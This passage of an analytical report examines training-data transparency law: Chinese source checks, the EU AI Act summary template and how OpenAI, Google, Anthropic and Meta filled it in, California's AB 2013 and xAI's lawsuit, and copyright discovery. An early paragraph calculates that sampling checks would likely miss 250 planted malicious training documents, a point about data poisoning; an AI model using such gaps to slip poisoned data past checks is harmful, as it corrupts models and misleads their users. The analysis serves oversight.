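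China regulates the content of the data more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that provide these services to the public to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the checks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider must assess a source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check the data again after collection. It also needs a licence for open data, a contract for purchased data and collection records for data it gathered itself.

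These duties are more concrete than the European ones, but a source can pass the checks and still be dangerous. The health forum would easily stay below 5 per cent if most of its posts were harmless. The list of prohibited content also starts with political offences such as inciting subversion of the state, so a high pass rate partly measures censorship.

The checks would also find few planted documents. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 per cent of these must pass. If 250 malicious documents were hidden among 100 million, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them (4,000 × 250 / 100 million). Automated checks cover at least a tenth of the data, so they would process about 25 of the malicious documents, but the software would have to recognise them.

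### The cost of keeping records

Critics usually object that nobody can keep such records for trillions of tokens. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this argument on Techdirt in June 2026 against AB 412, a Californian bill. The bill would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of those works, and that copyright information online is often missing or impossible to verify. The foundation expects the burden to entrench the largest companies.

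This is a good argument against making developers identify the owner of every work, but a much weaker one against making them record where and when they obtained a page. A crawler needs the page's address to fetch it and can save that address automatically. Most of the expense comes from reconstructing records later, as the Data Provenance Initiative's annotators did by hand. A developer that buys or downloads a dataset can ask for its record at the time, although a small developer may have little power to insist.

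Apertus, a family of open models that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, is also openly documented, like Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. The developers trained the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available data, and published the code for reconstructing that data. They also removed pages from older crawls if the website had since opted out, which reduced their English web text by less than a tenth.

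A commercial provider would have stronger reasons than these developers not to publish its sources, but it could still record them for its own engineers and the AI Office.

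## Public disclosure of training data

A developer can keep detailed records of its training data and publish almost none of them, but the EU and California both require it to publish a summary. Most of the European summaries have appeared since July 2026, so it has only recently become possible to compare the largest companies' disclosures with the legal requirements.

### The European template, field by field

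The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content that follows an official template. The European Commission published the template and its guidance in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but the Commission also intended it for researchers, people whose personal data went into a model, and firms that want to check how diverse the data is. It must cover every stage of training, but it need not cover documents that a finished product only looks up while answering a question.

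Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish the summary by the day they put a new model on the EU market. The AI Office could enforce this only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps in the summary where the information is lost or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but must state and justify them.

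OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release, shows how one large provider fills in the form.

The first part identifies the provider, the model and any earlier model the provider modified to make it. The provider then ticks a size band for each modality, or kind of content. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. For images, the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. OpenAI ticked the top band for all four modalities.

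The top text band no longer distinguishes models very well. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that SmolLM3, an open Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same band as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The form also omits the proportion of data from each source, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

Public datasets are collections that anyone can download free of charge. The provider must name one only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data used for a given modality. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of 100,000 pirated books, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to 10 billion. The provider could therefore describe it in general terms without naming it, even though the summary is supposed to help people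 such as the books' authors.

OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, as a source of text. OpenAI also ticked images, audio and video in this part of the form, but names no datasets for them. If a provider uses 33 or fewer public image datasets, at least one must exceed 3 per cent of the total. So either OpenAI used at least 34 public image datasets, with none above the 3 per cent threshold, or its list is incomplete.

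Providers have to disclose less about private data. For datasets licensed from copyright holders or their representatives, they only have to confirm that they have such licences and indicate the data's modalities. The Commission reasons that the copyright holders are parties to the contracts and already know about the use. This is less obviously true of a photographer whose agency signed the contract than of a newspaper that signed its own. Providers must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. OpenAI answered the licensing question by adding an "Other" box to the yes and no boxes, with a note about its "broad partnerships".

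The part on scraped data covers content that the provider collected from websites or had others collect for it. The provider must name its crawlers, explain how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, give the period of collection and describe the kinds of site crawled. It must also list the top 10 per cent of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. For a crawl of 2 million domains, a large provider would list 200,000 and a small firm 1,000.

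Third-party archives such as Common Crawl count as public datasets, so a provider that takes all its web text from Common Crawl doesn't have to list any domains. This is a fairly large loophole, since the listing rule would apply to the same pages if the provider had crawled them itself.

OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so somebody else must have collected the earliest material. In the field for domain names, it lists categories such as patent repositories, "legal and government resources" and document-sharing services, but no domain names. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers either, which makes it hard for a site's owner to block them.

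Two questions concern user data: whether the provider trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings, but a reader who saw only the first answer might well conclude that it does not.

For synthetic data, the provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it and describe any others. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without identifying them. This is one of the more informative parts of the form because it partly reveals which models' outputs were used for training. A catch-all field covers other sources, such as scanned books and examples that the provider paid people to write.

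The last part covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, especially child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so a reader cannot tell whether it checked its images against lists of known abuse images. LAION apparently omitted that check when it first released its dataset. AIAL found similar wording in Microsoft's documents, and no mention of removing abuse images in xAI's summary for Grok.

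### California's twelve items

California has no official form for the documentation that AB 2013 requires developers to post on their websites. The table lists the law's twelve items beside the nearest European fields. The items come from AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the law's text in a database of AI laws.

| California's item | Nearest field in the EU template |
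|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; top scraped domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | Size band for each modality |
| 4. Types of data points or labels | Types of content |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trade mark or patent | No direct question |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has commercial licences, and for which modalities |
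| 7. Whether they include personal information | User data, and some dataset descriptions |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | Opt-outs and illegal content only |
| 10. Period of collection | Latest date overall; start and end dates for crawling |
| 11. Dates of first use in development | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | The same, plus the names of some of the models |

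On paper, California's law is broader in some ways. It defines training to include testing and validation, so the documentation should also cover the data used for those. The first item has no size threshold, so read literally, it would require a developer to identify the source or owner of every dataset. But the law does not require crawler names, domain names, or an account of opt-outs or illegal content.

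Lawmakers also weakened the bill before it passed. Opponents complained about vague terms, technical feasibility and trade secrets, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Amendments then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of exact numbers.

The filings vary in detail. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI had posted a short document that mentions public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google's statement is equally brief and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. xAI sued to block the law. The researchers considered none of the three filings specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Without a template, a developer can answer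 the question about sources by naming categories, and omissions are harder to identify.

### What an illustrator could learn

Suppose an illustrator has 300 drawings on her own website, posts more on a large art-sharing site and sells some through a picture agency. She wants to know whether a provider trained a model on her work, and whether she can keep it out of future training.

A fully completed European summary would help her somewhat. If the provider had crawled the art-sharing site, the site would very probably be on the list of domains, but she still would not know whether the crawler had copied her drawings. If the provider crawled 2 million sites, the list would cover only the 200,000 that supplied the most content, and her own site, with 300 drawings, is unlikely to be among them. She would find out that the provider had licensed some images, but not whether her agency had supplied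 them.

She would have the best chance of finding out if the provider named a public dataset. If the dataset consisted of links to images, as LAION-5B did, she could search it for her own web address. A match would be good evidence that the model was trained on her picture, although the provider might have filtered it out before training.

The European Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain for training. This would help a copyright holder more than any field in the disclosure form.

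OpenAI's actual summary for GPT-6 Astra is much less useful to her. She would learn that the company used more than a billion images, some from public sources and some through partnerships, and that its crawler is called GPTBot. She could block GPTBot from her site in future, but she could not tell whether OpenAI already had her drawings.

In California, she could read Google's acknowledgement that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. This is a small advantage of the Californian law, since the European form has no direct question about copyright. But the same is probably true of almost any model trained on the open web, and the acknowledgement gives her no reason to think that her own drawings were included.

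### Grading the summaries

A research project at AIAL, which also involved Mozilla, has tried to measure the quality of the European summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 questions, which they call metrics. One metric is whether the provider gives its name, and another is whether it gives contact details. An evaluator awards 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 otherwise.

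The evaluator multiplies each mark by a weight between 1 and 25, which reflects how much the researchers think the information matters. Marks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and marks for accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* converts the percentages into grades: 95 or more is an A+, 90 an A, 80 a B+, 75 a B, 60 a C+, 50 a C, 40 a D+, 25 a D, and anything lower an F.

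These grades do not measure compliance with the law, mainly because the researchers count optional fields as required in order to reward providers that volunteer more. If the compulsory fields carry 80 per cent of the marks, a provider that fills them in perfectly but leaves the optional ones blank gets a B+, although it has done everything the template requires.

Other features make the grades more generous. More than a third of the metrics (84 of 242) cover basic information about the provider, the model or the document itself, such as its structure and date. The researchers also assume that entries are accurate unless something in the document contradicts them. The weights are a matter of judgement. One person scored each of the first summaries and a second then checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people score them independently.

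In January 2026, the researchers looked for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They assessed five documents from other providers. Apertus, the Swiss family of open models, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and the image model Bria 3.2 also scored fairly well.

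The fifth document was for Microsoft's Phi-4 and scored 33 and 25 per cent. It resembled the template, but Microsoft had not labelled it a public summary. In answer to the question of whether it used public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it follows all laws on personal information.

At that point the largest providers still described their training data in a sentence or a paragraph. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quoted the passages for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and suggested that the companies were buying time until enforcement began. The dates fit this explanation. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in late March that only four providers had published summaries. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content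 for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, four and three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training data summaries and judged that 20 were missing. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 found and 46 missing. Although the number of summaries had doubled, the share of models with one fell from about 66 to 63 per cent.

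Both counts are rough. The 80 include Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, 2023 models that do not need a summary until August 2027. The list of missing summaries is the group's preliminary view. It contains 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic and four each from OpenAI and IBM. It may be too short, because it contains none from Moonshot or Alibaba, and neither company has a summary on the tracker. Some Chinese providers have begun to comply. In August the group could find a summary from only one, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries.

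Each cell in the next table shows a transparency score followed by a usefulness score, both from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. Baguettotron and Monad are small language models from Pleias, a French company. "n/a" means the researchers had nothing to score.

| Model | Grades | Overall, % | Public datasets, % | Scraped data, % | User data, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
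| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ / A+ | 97 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 100 / n/a | 100 / n/a |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A / A+ | 90 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 100 / n/a | 100 / n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ / D+ | 66 / 47 | 46 / 7 | 73 / 24 | 74 / 50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C / D+ | 58 / 49 | 41 / 44 | 69 / 24 | 45 / 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ / C | 60 / 53 | 6 / 0 | 61 / 39 | 45 / 50 |
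| Muse Spark (Meta) | C / D+ | 53 / 48 | 32 / 44 | 55 / 24 | 86 / 100 |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can produce good summaries, well-funded companies can too. The comparison is not entirely fair, because small teams often have simpler data. The makers of Apertus reported that they ran no crawler and used no user data, so they could answer "no" in those parts of the template without losing marks. Bria used only licensed images, and the template requires very little information about those, so its high grades don't mean that outsiders know whose images it used.

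The column for public datasets is a better comparison because all six summaries had to cover these. The gap there is even wider than in the overall scores. Naming a dataset that anyone can download takes little work, so the complexity of the data is a weak excuse. Google's summary scored 6 and 0 per cent in this part. Maynard notes that Google answered only three of the form's six questions about sources, and that a blank means "not stated" rather than "no".

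### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is older than the European template and covers much more than data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it. Twenty of the 34 resource indicators concern data. One is for disclosing the five largest sources of licensed data, and another is for describing the dataset well enough that an outsider could reproduce it.

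The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team gathered public information, with some help from AI agents whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could clarify their practices before the team finalized the scores.

The indicators require specific answers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a score of 0 for how OpenAI acquires its data. OpenAI had answered with a sentence listing public information and information from partners, users and trainers. It used nearly the same sentence for GPT-5 and in its California filing.

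The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

Not all of the fall from 58 to 40 reflects greater secrecy by companies. In 2025, the researchers changed many of the indicators and added some on data acquisition and on monitoring after release. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which lowered the average. In 2024, every company in the Index submitted a report, and these reports made much new information public. Some companies did not submit one in 2025, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

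Some of the decline is harder to explain away. Meta submitted a report and still lost 29 points. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6 points, few enough that the new indicators could account for the losses.

The same company can look quite different in the Index and the tracker. IBM leads the Index by a wide margin, but the tracker's researchers could find no European summary for four of IBM's recent Granite models. The Index scores also predate the summaries of summer 2026, so they may understate what companies such as OpenAI now disclose about data.

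### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency policies tend to wrongly assume that the required information serves the law's purpose, that companies will provide it accurately, and that providing it will change how they behave. They call the resulting problems the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. They wrote before the large providers had filed their European summaries, which can now be used to test the argument.

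The specification gap is clearest for copyright. The illustrator needs what the researchers call membership access, a way to submit a drawing and get a yes or no on whether the model was trained on it. Neither law provides this. A description of the data is enough for some other purposes, such as learning whether a provider trains on personal information at all.

However, the published summaries suggest that the European specification is only part of the problem. A list of 200,000 domains would be useful to many website owners, and the template requires such a list from large providers, but OpenAI did not supply it. If the AI Office made providers supply the list, copyright holders would learn much more without any change to the law.

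The enforcement gap covers both companies that file nothing and companies that file inaccurate information. Shen and colleagues compare it to the enforcement of American food labels, a common model for AI disclosure. In 1994, random samples showed that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the responsible agencies later stopped this sampling. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency, and the likely civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer might sensibly prefer that risk to publishing details that could help a copyright owner sue it. Under the EU law, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

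The rush of European summaries around 2 August 2026 is fairly good evidence that the prospect of enforcement makes companies file, but much weaker evidence that it makes them file good summaries, since these omitted domain names. The summaries' accuracy is still almost untested. Maynard points out that no outside auditor confirms the answers, so if a provider says it did not use user data, readers have only its word. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

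The impact gap is the gap between publishing information about training data and improving the data. To close it, people must understand the information, have an alternative to choose, and put enough pressure on companies to improve their data and not just their paperwork. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, manufacturers reported it as an ingredient more often, because declaring too much was less risky for them than declaring too little. An AI developer could similarly declare that its data "may include" everything.

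The first condition is partly met, since specialists read the summaries and explain them to others. The second is not met for a customer who needs one of the most capable models, because none of the four largest American providers in the table above earned more than a C+. The early signs for the third are not encouraging. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra summary almost four weeks after AIAL criticised the first large batch as vague, and the summary received the same scores as the one for GPT-5.2 in every section. Anthropic's scores for public datasets rose slightly between two of its models, from 36 to 41 per cent for transparency.

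Even a willing provider may not improve steadily. Of the four providers that the researchers contacted about their first assessments, only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote, and it promised to correct the problems. Its next summary, for Apertus v1.5, scored 86 per cent for transparency, down from 90, perhaps partly because the researchers had more to assess in the section on scraped data. None of this shows whether any provider has changed its training data, and four months of enforcement may be too short to tell.

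When asked for a list of individual works, large providers can rightly reply that the EU AI Act requires only a summary of training data. The European Commission agrees that such a list would go beyond the Act, whose recitals call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed".

The Act requires providers to follow the template, and the instructions for the domain-name field explicitly require domain names, with "example.com" as an illustration and a downloadable file as one way to supply them. A provider could still argue, with some force, that a paragraph about categories of website is enough. The recitals suggest listing the main datasets and giving a "narrative explanation" of other sources, and the Commission's own notice describes the domain list as being in "summarised narrative form". But a list of ten per cent of the sites is already a summary of the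 full list. The argument is weaker still for the simpler fields, because a summary can name a crawler or answer yes or no without becoming an inventory.

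## Trade secrets, free speech and proof in court

Providers often defend vague summaries by calling their training data a trade secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument in a federal lawsuit that seeks to block California's AB 2013 as unconstitutional. In copyright cases, this secrecy may leave an author unable to prove that her work was in the training data.

### The argument for secrecy

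xAI's property argument has three premises:

1. A provider's choice and mix of training data is valuable because rivals do not know it.
2. Publishing what the law requires would destroy that value.
3. A state that destroys the value of a trade secret takes private property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unless the state pays for it.

The first premise is plausible. Suppose a provider spends $20 million on trial runs and discovers that tripling the share of old engineering manuals in its training data makes its model much better at physics. A rival that learned this could skip the trials. But much of what goes into a model is no secret. xAI conceded in its complaint, PPC Land reports, that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". Anyone can also copy the published recipes of Olmo 3 or K2-Horizon, so the valuable part of a provider's recipe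 is whatever it does differently.

The second premise is weaker because the secret in the example is a proportion, and AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose proportions. Even exact counts of data points would not reveal those proportions, because developers train a model on some sources several times and use only part of others.

Naming a source could reveal more. If the manuals came from one obscure archive, a rival that knew the owner's name could buy the same data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's argument, in its reply brief, that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is a fair worry about naming an unusual archive, but not about using a phrase like "licensed technical documents". So the premise depends on whether a developer may meet the law's "sources or owners" requirement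 with a category, as the large developers have mostly done so far.

The precedents on the third premise are mixed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay, but that a company cannot reasonably expect secrecy for data it hands over when the law already allows disclosure. The argument is therefore stronger for older models. AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, when providers could not have known about the law, while a provider that releases a model in 2026 does know about it.

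In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, in order of quantity, for possible publication. The ruling is probably the most helpful precedent for xAI, but a ranked list of ingredients is much closer to a recipe than anything AB 2013 clearly requires.

xAI also has a free-speech argument, which does not depend on trade secrets. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and AB 2013 makes a company publish statements about its product. Food manufacturers have to do this too, so the dispute is mostly about how good a reason the state needs. American courts choose among three tests:

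- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. Few laws survive this.
- Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a rule that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

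### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argued that the law was too vague to follow.

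The next day xAI posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. If the summary was enough to comply with the law, the law had taken nothing from xAI, but if it was not, xAI was breaking the law. xAI read the law as requiring more than the summary, and California would not promise not to enforce it against the company. Judge Jesus Bernal therefore accepted that xAI faced a real enough threat to bring the case.

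In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI warned in its motion that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The law has now been in force for eleven months without gutting the industry, but this is a weak test of the prediction because the leading developers' filings have been so general.

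Judge Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. On the property claim, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general instead of its own practices. According to PPC Land's account of the order, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI may be able to fix this by submitting confidential evidence, which courts can receive under seal. The vagueness claim also failed at this stage, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset", which it argued was unclear, throughout its complaint.

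xAI's free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. The judge reasoned that a duty to inform the public directly normally faces strict scrutiny, unless it concerns commercial speech. He found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could usefully judge a model from facts about its training data. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law goes further than it needs to, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

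The court's refusal to suspend AB 2013 before trial did not settle whether the law is constitutional. A company seeking such a suspension must show that it is likely to win, so a court can refuse even if the company has a distinct possibility of winning. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that the court "was not blessing the law's constitutionality".

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Its brief in May argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough, and that the judge had speculated that the state might find a better one later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises it). California replied in July that facts which help people choose a product are "classic commercial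 speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also said that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases and limitations might come from, and that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to publish.

Several groups filed briefs supporting California, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for more protection of speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that this law does not seem to burden xAI unduly.

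Each side has trouble reconciling its two main positions. xAI says that a summary would reveal a great deal to rivals and nothing to consumers. This is possible, since rivals are experts, but experts also advise consumers. California says that a summary can be too general to expose a secret and still specific enough to inform a buyer. That is also possible, but a description such as "publicly available data" is too general to inform a buyer. If California accepts vaguer summaries, it takes less from xAI, but it becomes harder to say what the law achieves.

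At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question matters because almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer. One possible limit is that the state may require facts that bear on a buyer's choice, at a level of detail that does not let a competitor copy the product. This limit would allow most of AB 2013 but probably not a demand for exact proportions.

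The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings until it does. If it upholds his decision, the law stays in force and the case goes back to him for a full hearing. If it reverses, California probably cannot enforce the law against xAI while the case continues.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could matter more than the result. xAI wants the court to confine the *Zauderer* test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this limit would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with ordinary disclosure rules in other industries. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind the federal courts that hear challenges to SB 53, and federal courts in New York might find it persuasive but would not have to follow it.

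### Proving use without seeing the data

In a copyright case, the claimant normally has to prove that the defendant copied her work. Secrecy makes this difficult when the copying happened during training, as a recent European case illustrates.

Like Company, which runs news sites in Hungary, sued Google, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them in its answers. The dispute involves a story about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

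On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions because they were hypothetical. He said that nothing supported the assumption that Google had used Like Company's articles for training, and that in any case training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers. Better evidence would therefore have addressed only the first reason.

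He treated the chatbot's answers differently. In a heading in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he writes that the articles "have presumably been used by the Gemini chatbot". Publishers can ask a chatbot about their own stories and read the replies, whereas training happens on the provider's computers and usually leaves no evidence so easy to see. He advised that an answer may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article.

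Like Company might lose even with proof of training. In Szpunar's provisional view, the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The exception covers only works that the provider could lawfully access, and publishers can opt out of it. So a claimant may also need to know when and how the provider copied a page, and whether an opt-out was in place that day, but only the provider is likely to have the copying dates.

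Advocate General Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that Hungarian courts have referred two more generative AI cases to the Court. If the Court follows his opinion, European law on training may stay unsettled until a claimant can show that a provider used her work.

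A properly completed public summary could help with this, because it would list Like Company's portals if Google had crawled them and they were among the top 10 per cent of its domains. But providers do not have to publish summaries for models as old as the ones in this case until August 2027. European courts can order a defendant to produce evidence, but the claimant must first present the supporting evidence reasonably available to her.

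### Discovery as forced disclosure

American courts have a more powerful tool in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer the other side's questions under oath. A provider that has told the public almost nothing about its data may have to let the claimant's lawyers inspect that data, though usually under an order that keeps it confidential.

The best-known example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024. Their complaint focused on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Discovery showed that Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

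In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Its liability came from how it had obtained the books, which a record of dataset provenance would show and the description "publicly available data" would hide. The settlement also gave authors a searchable list of titles. A match shows that Anthropic downloaded the book from a pirate library, but not that it trained on the book.

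Discovery is slow and depends on the provider's answers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors, the plaintiffs asked Meta to admit what was in its training data. A magistrate judge found some of the replies "hopelessly vague" (Law360, *Magistrate Judge Rejects Meta's 'False Dichotomy,' Faults Some AI Discovery*, 2025). The next month Meta said it had "inadvertently" held back some 18,000 documents (Eslinger, *Meta's Held-Back Docs In AI Suit Merit Discovery, Authors Say*, 2025). Courts also limit what claimants can ask for. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) said one of the authors' requests sought "a staggering amount of data", and the authors narrowed it.

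Magazine publishers have met similar difficulties. In September 2026 Meta told claimants it had found only nine issues of their magazines in its training data, spread over 17 years. A monthly magazine publishes 204 issues in that time. The judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt is reasonable but proves nothing by itself. Meta may have filtered out most of the issues, or its search may have missed articles that had lost their titles and dates.

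This second possibility matters because claimants say that providers remove such details. In *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta*, a publisher alleges that Meta stripped copyright information from its works before training. In the *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), Meta argues that "to the extent that" it used any of the works, the use was fair. A defendant can therefore argue that any copying was lawful without admitting that it copied anything, so the publisher still has to find the copies. The trial is due in May 2027.

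Whether a provider can search its own data is also in dispute. According to Copyhype (2026), a group of newspapers led by The New York Times asked a court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its data. If large providers can search their data reliably, they have a much weaker excuse for not answering a simple question about one author's work.

Few people can use discovery. The illustrator with 300 drawings would have to file a lawsuit, persuade a judge that her claim was plausible and pay lawyers for perhaps two years before she learned whether her case was worth bringing.

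### Shifting the burden

One remedy is a presumption of use. A court would assume that the provider had used the claimant's work unless the provider showed otherwise. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a stricter version in a 2025 draft report on copyright and generative AI. If a provider had not met its transparency duties, the presumption would have been irrebuttable, meaning no evidence could overturn it. The resolution Parliament adopted in March 2026 favoured a rebuttable presumption instead.

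Suppose 100 illustrators sue a provider that used the work of 70 of them, but none can prove that it did. Under the ordinary rule, all 100 lose, and the court is wrong about 70. Under an irrebuttable presumption, all 100 establish use, and the court is wrong about 30. If the presumption is rebuttable and the provider's records disprove use in 25 of those 30 cases, the court is wrong about only 5.

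But if the provider used the work of only 5 of the 100 and kept no records, the court would be wrong about 95 of them under the presumption, compared with 5 under the ordinary rule. A presumption therefore works best against providers that copied widely. It also gives all providers a strong reason to keep searchable records, whereas at present a provider with poor records may be better off in court than one with good records.

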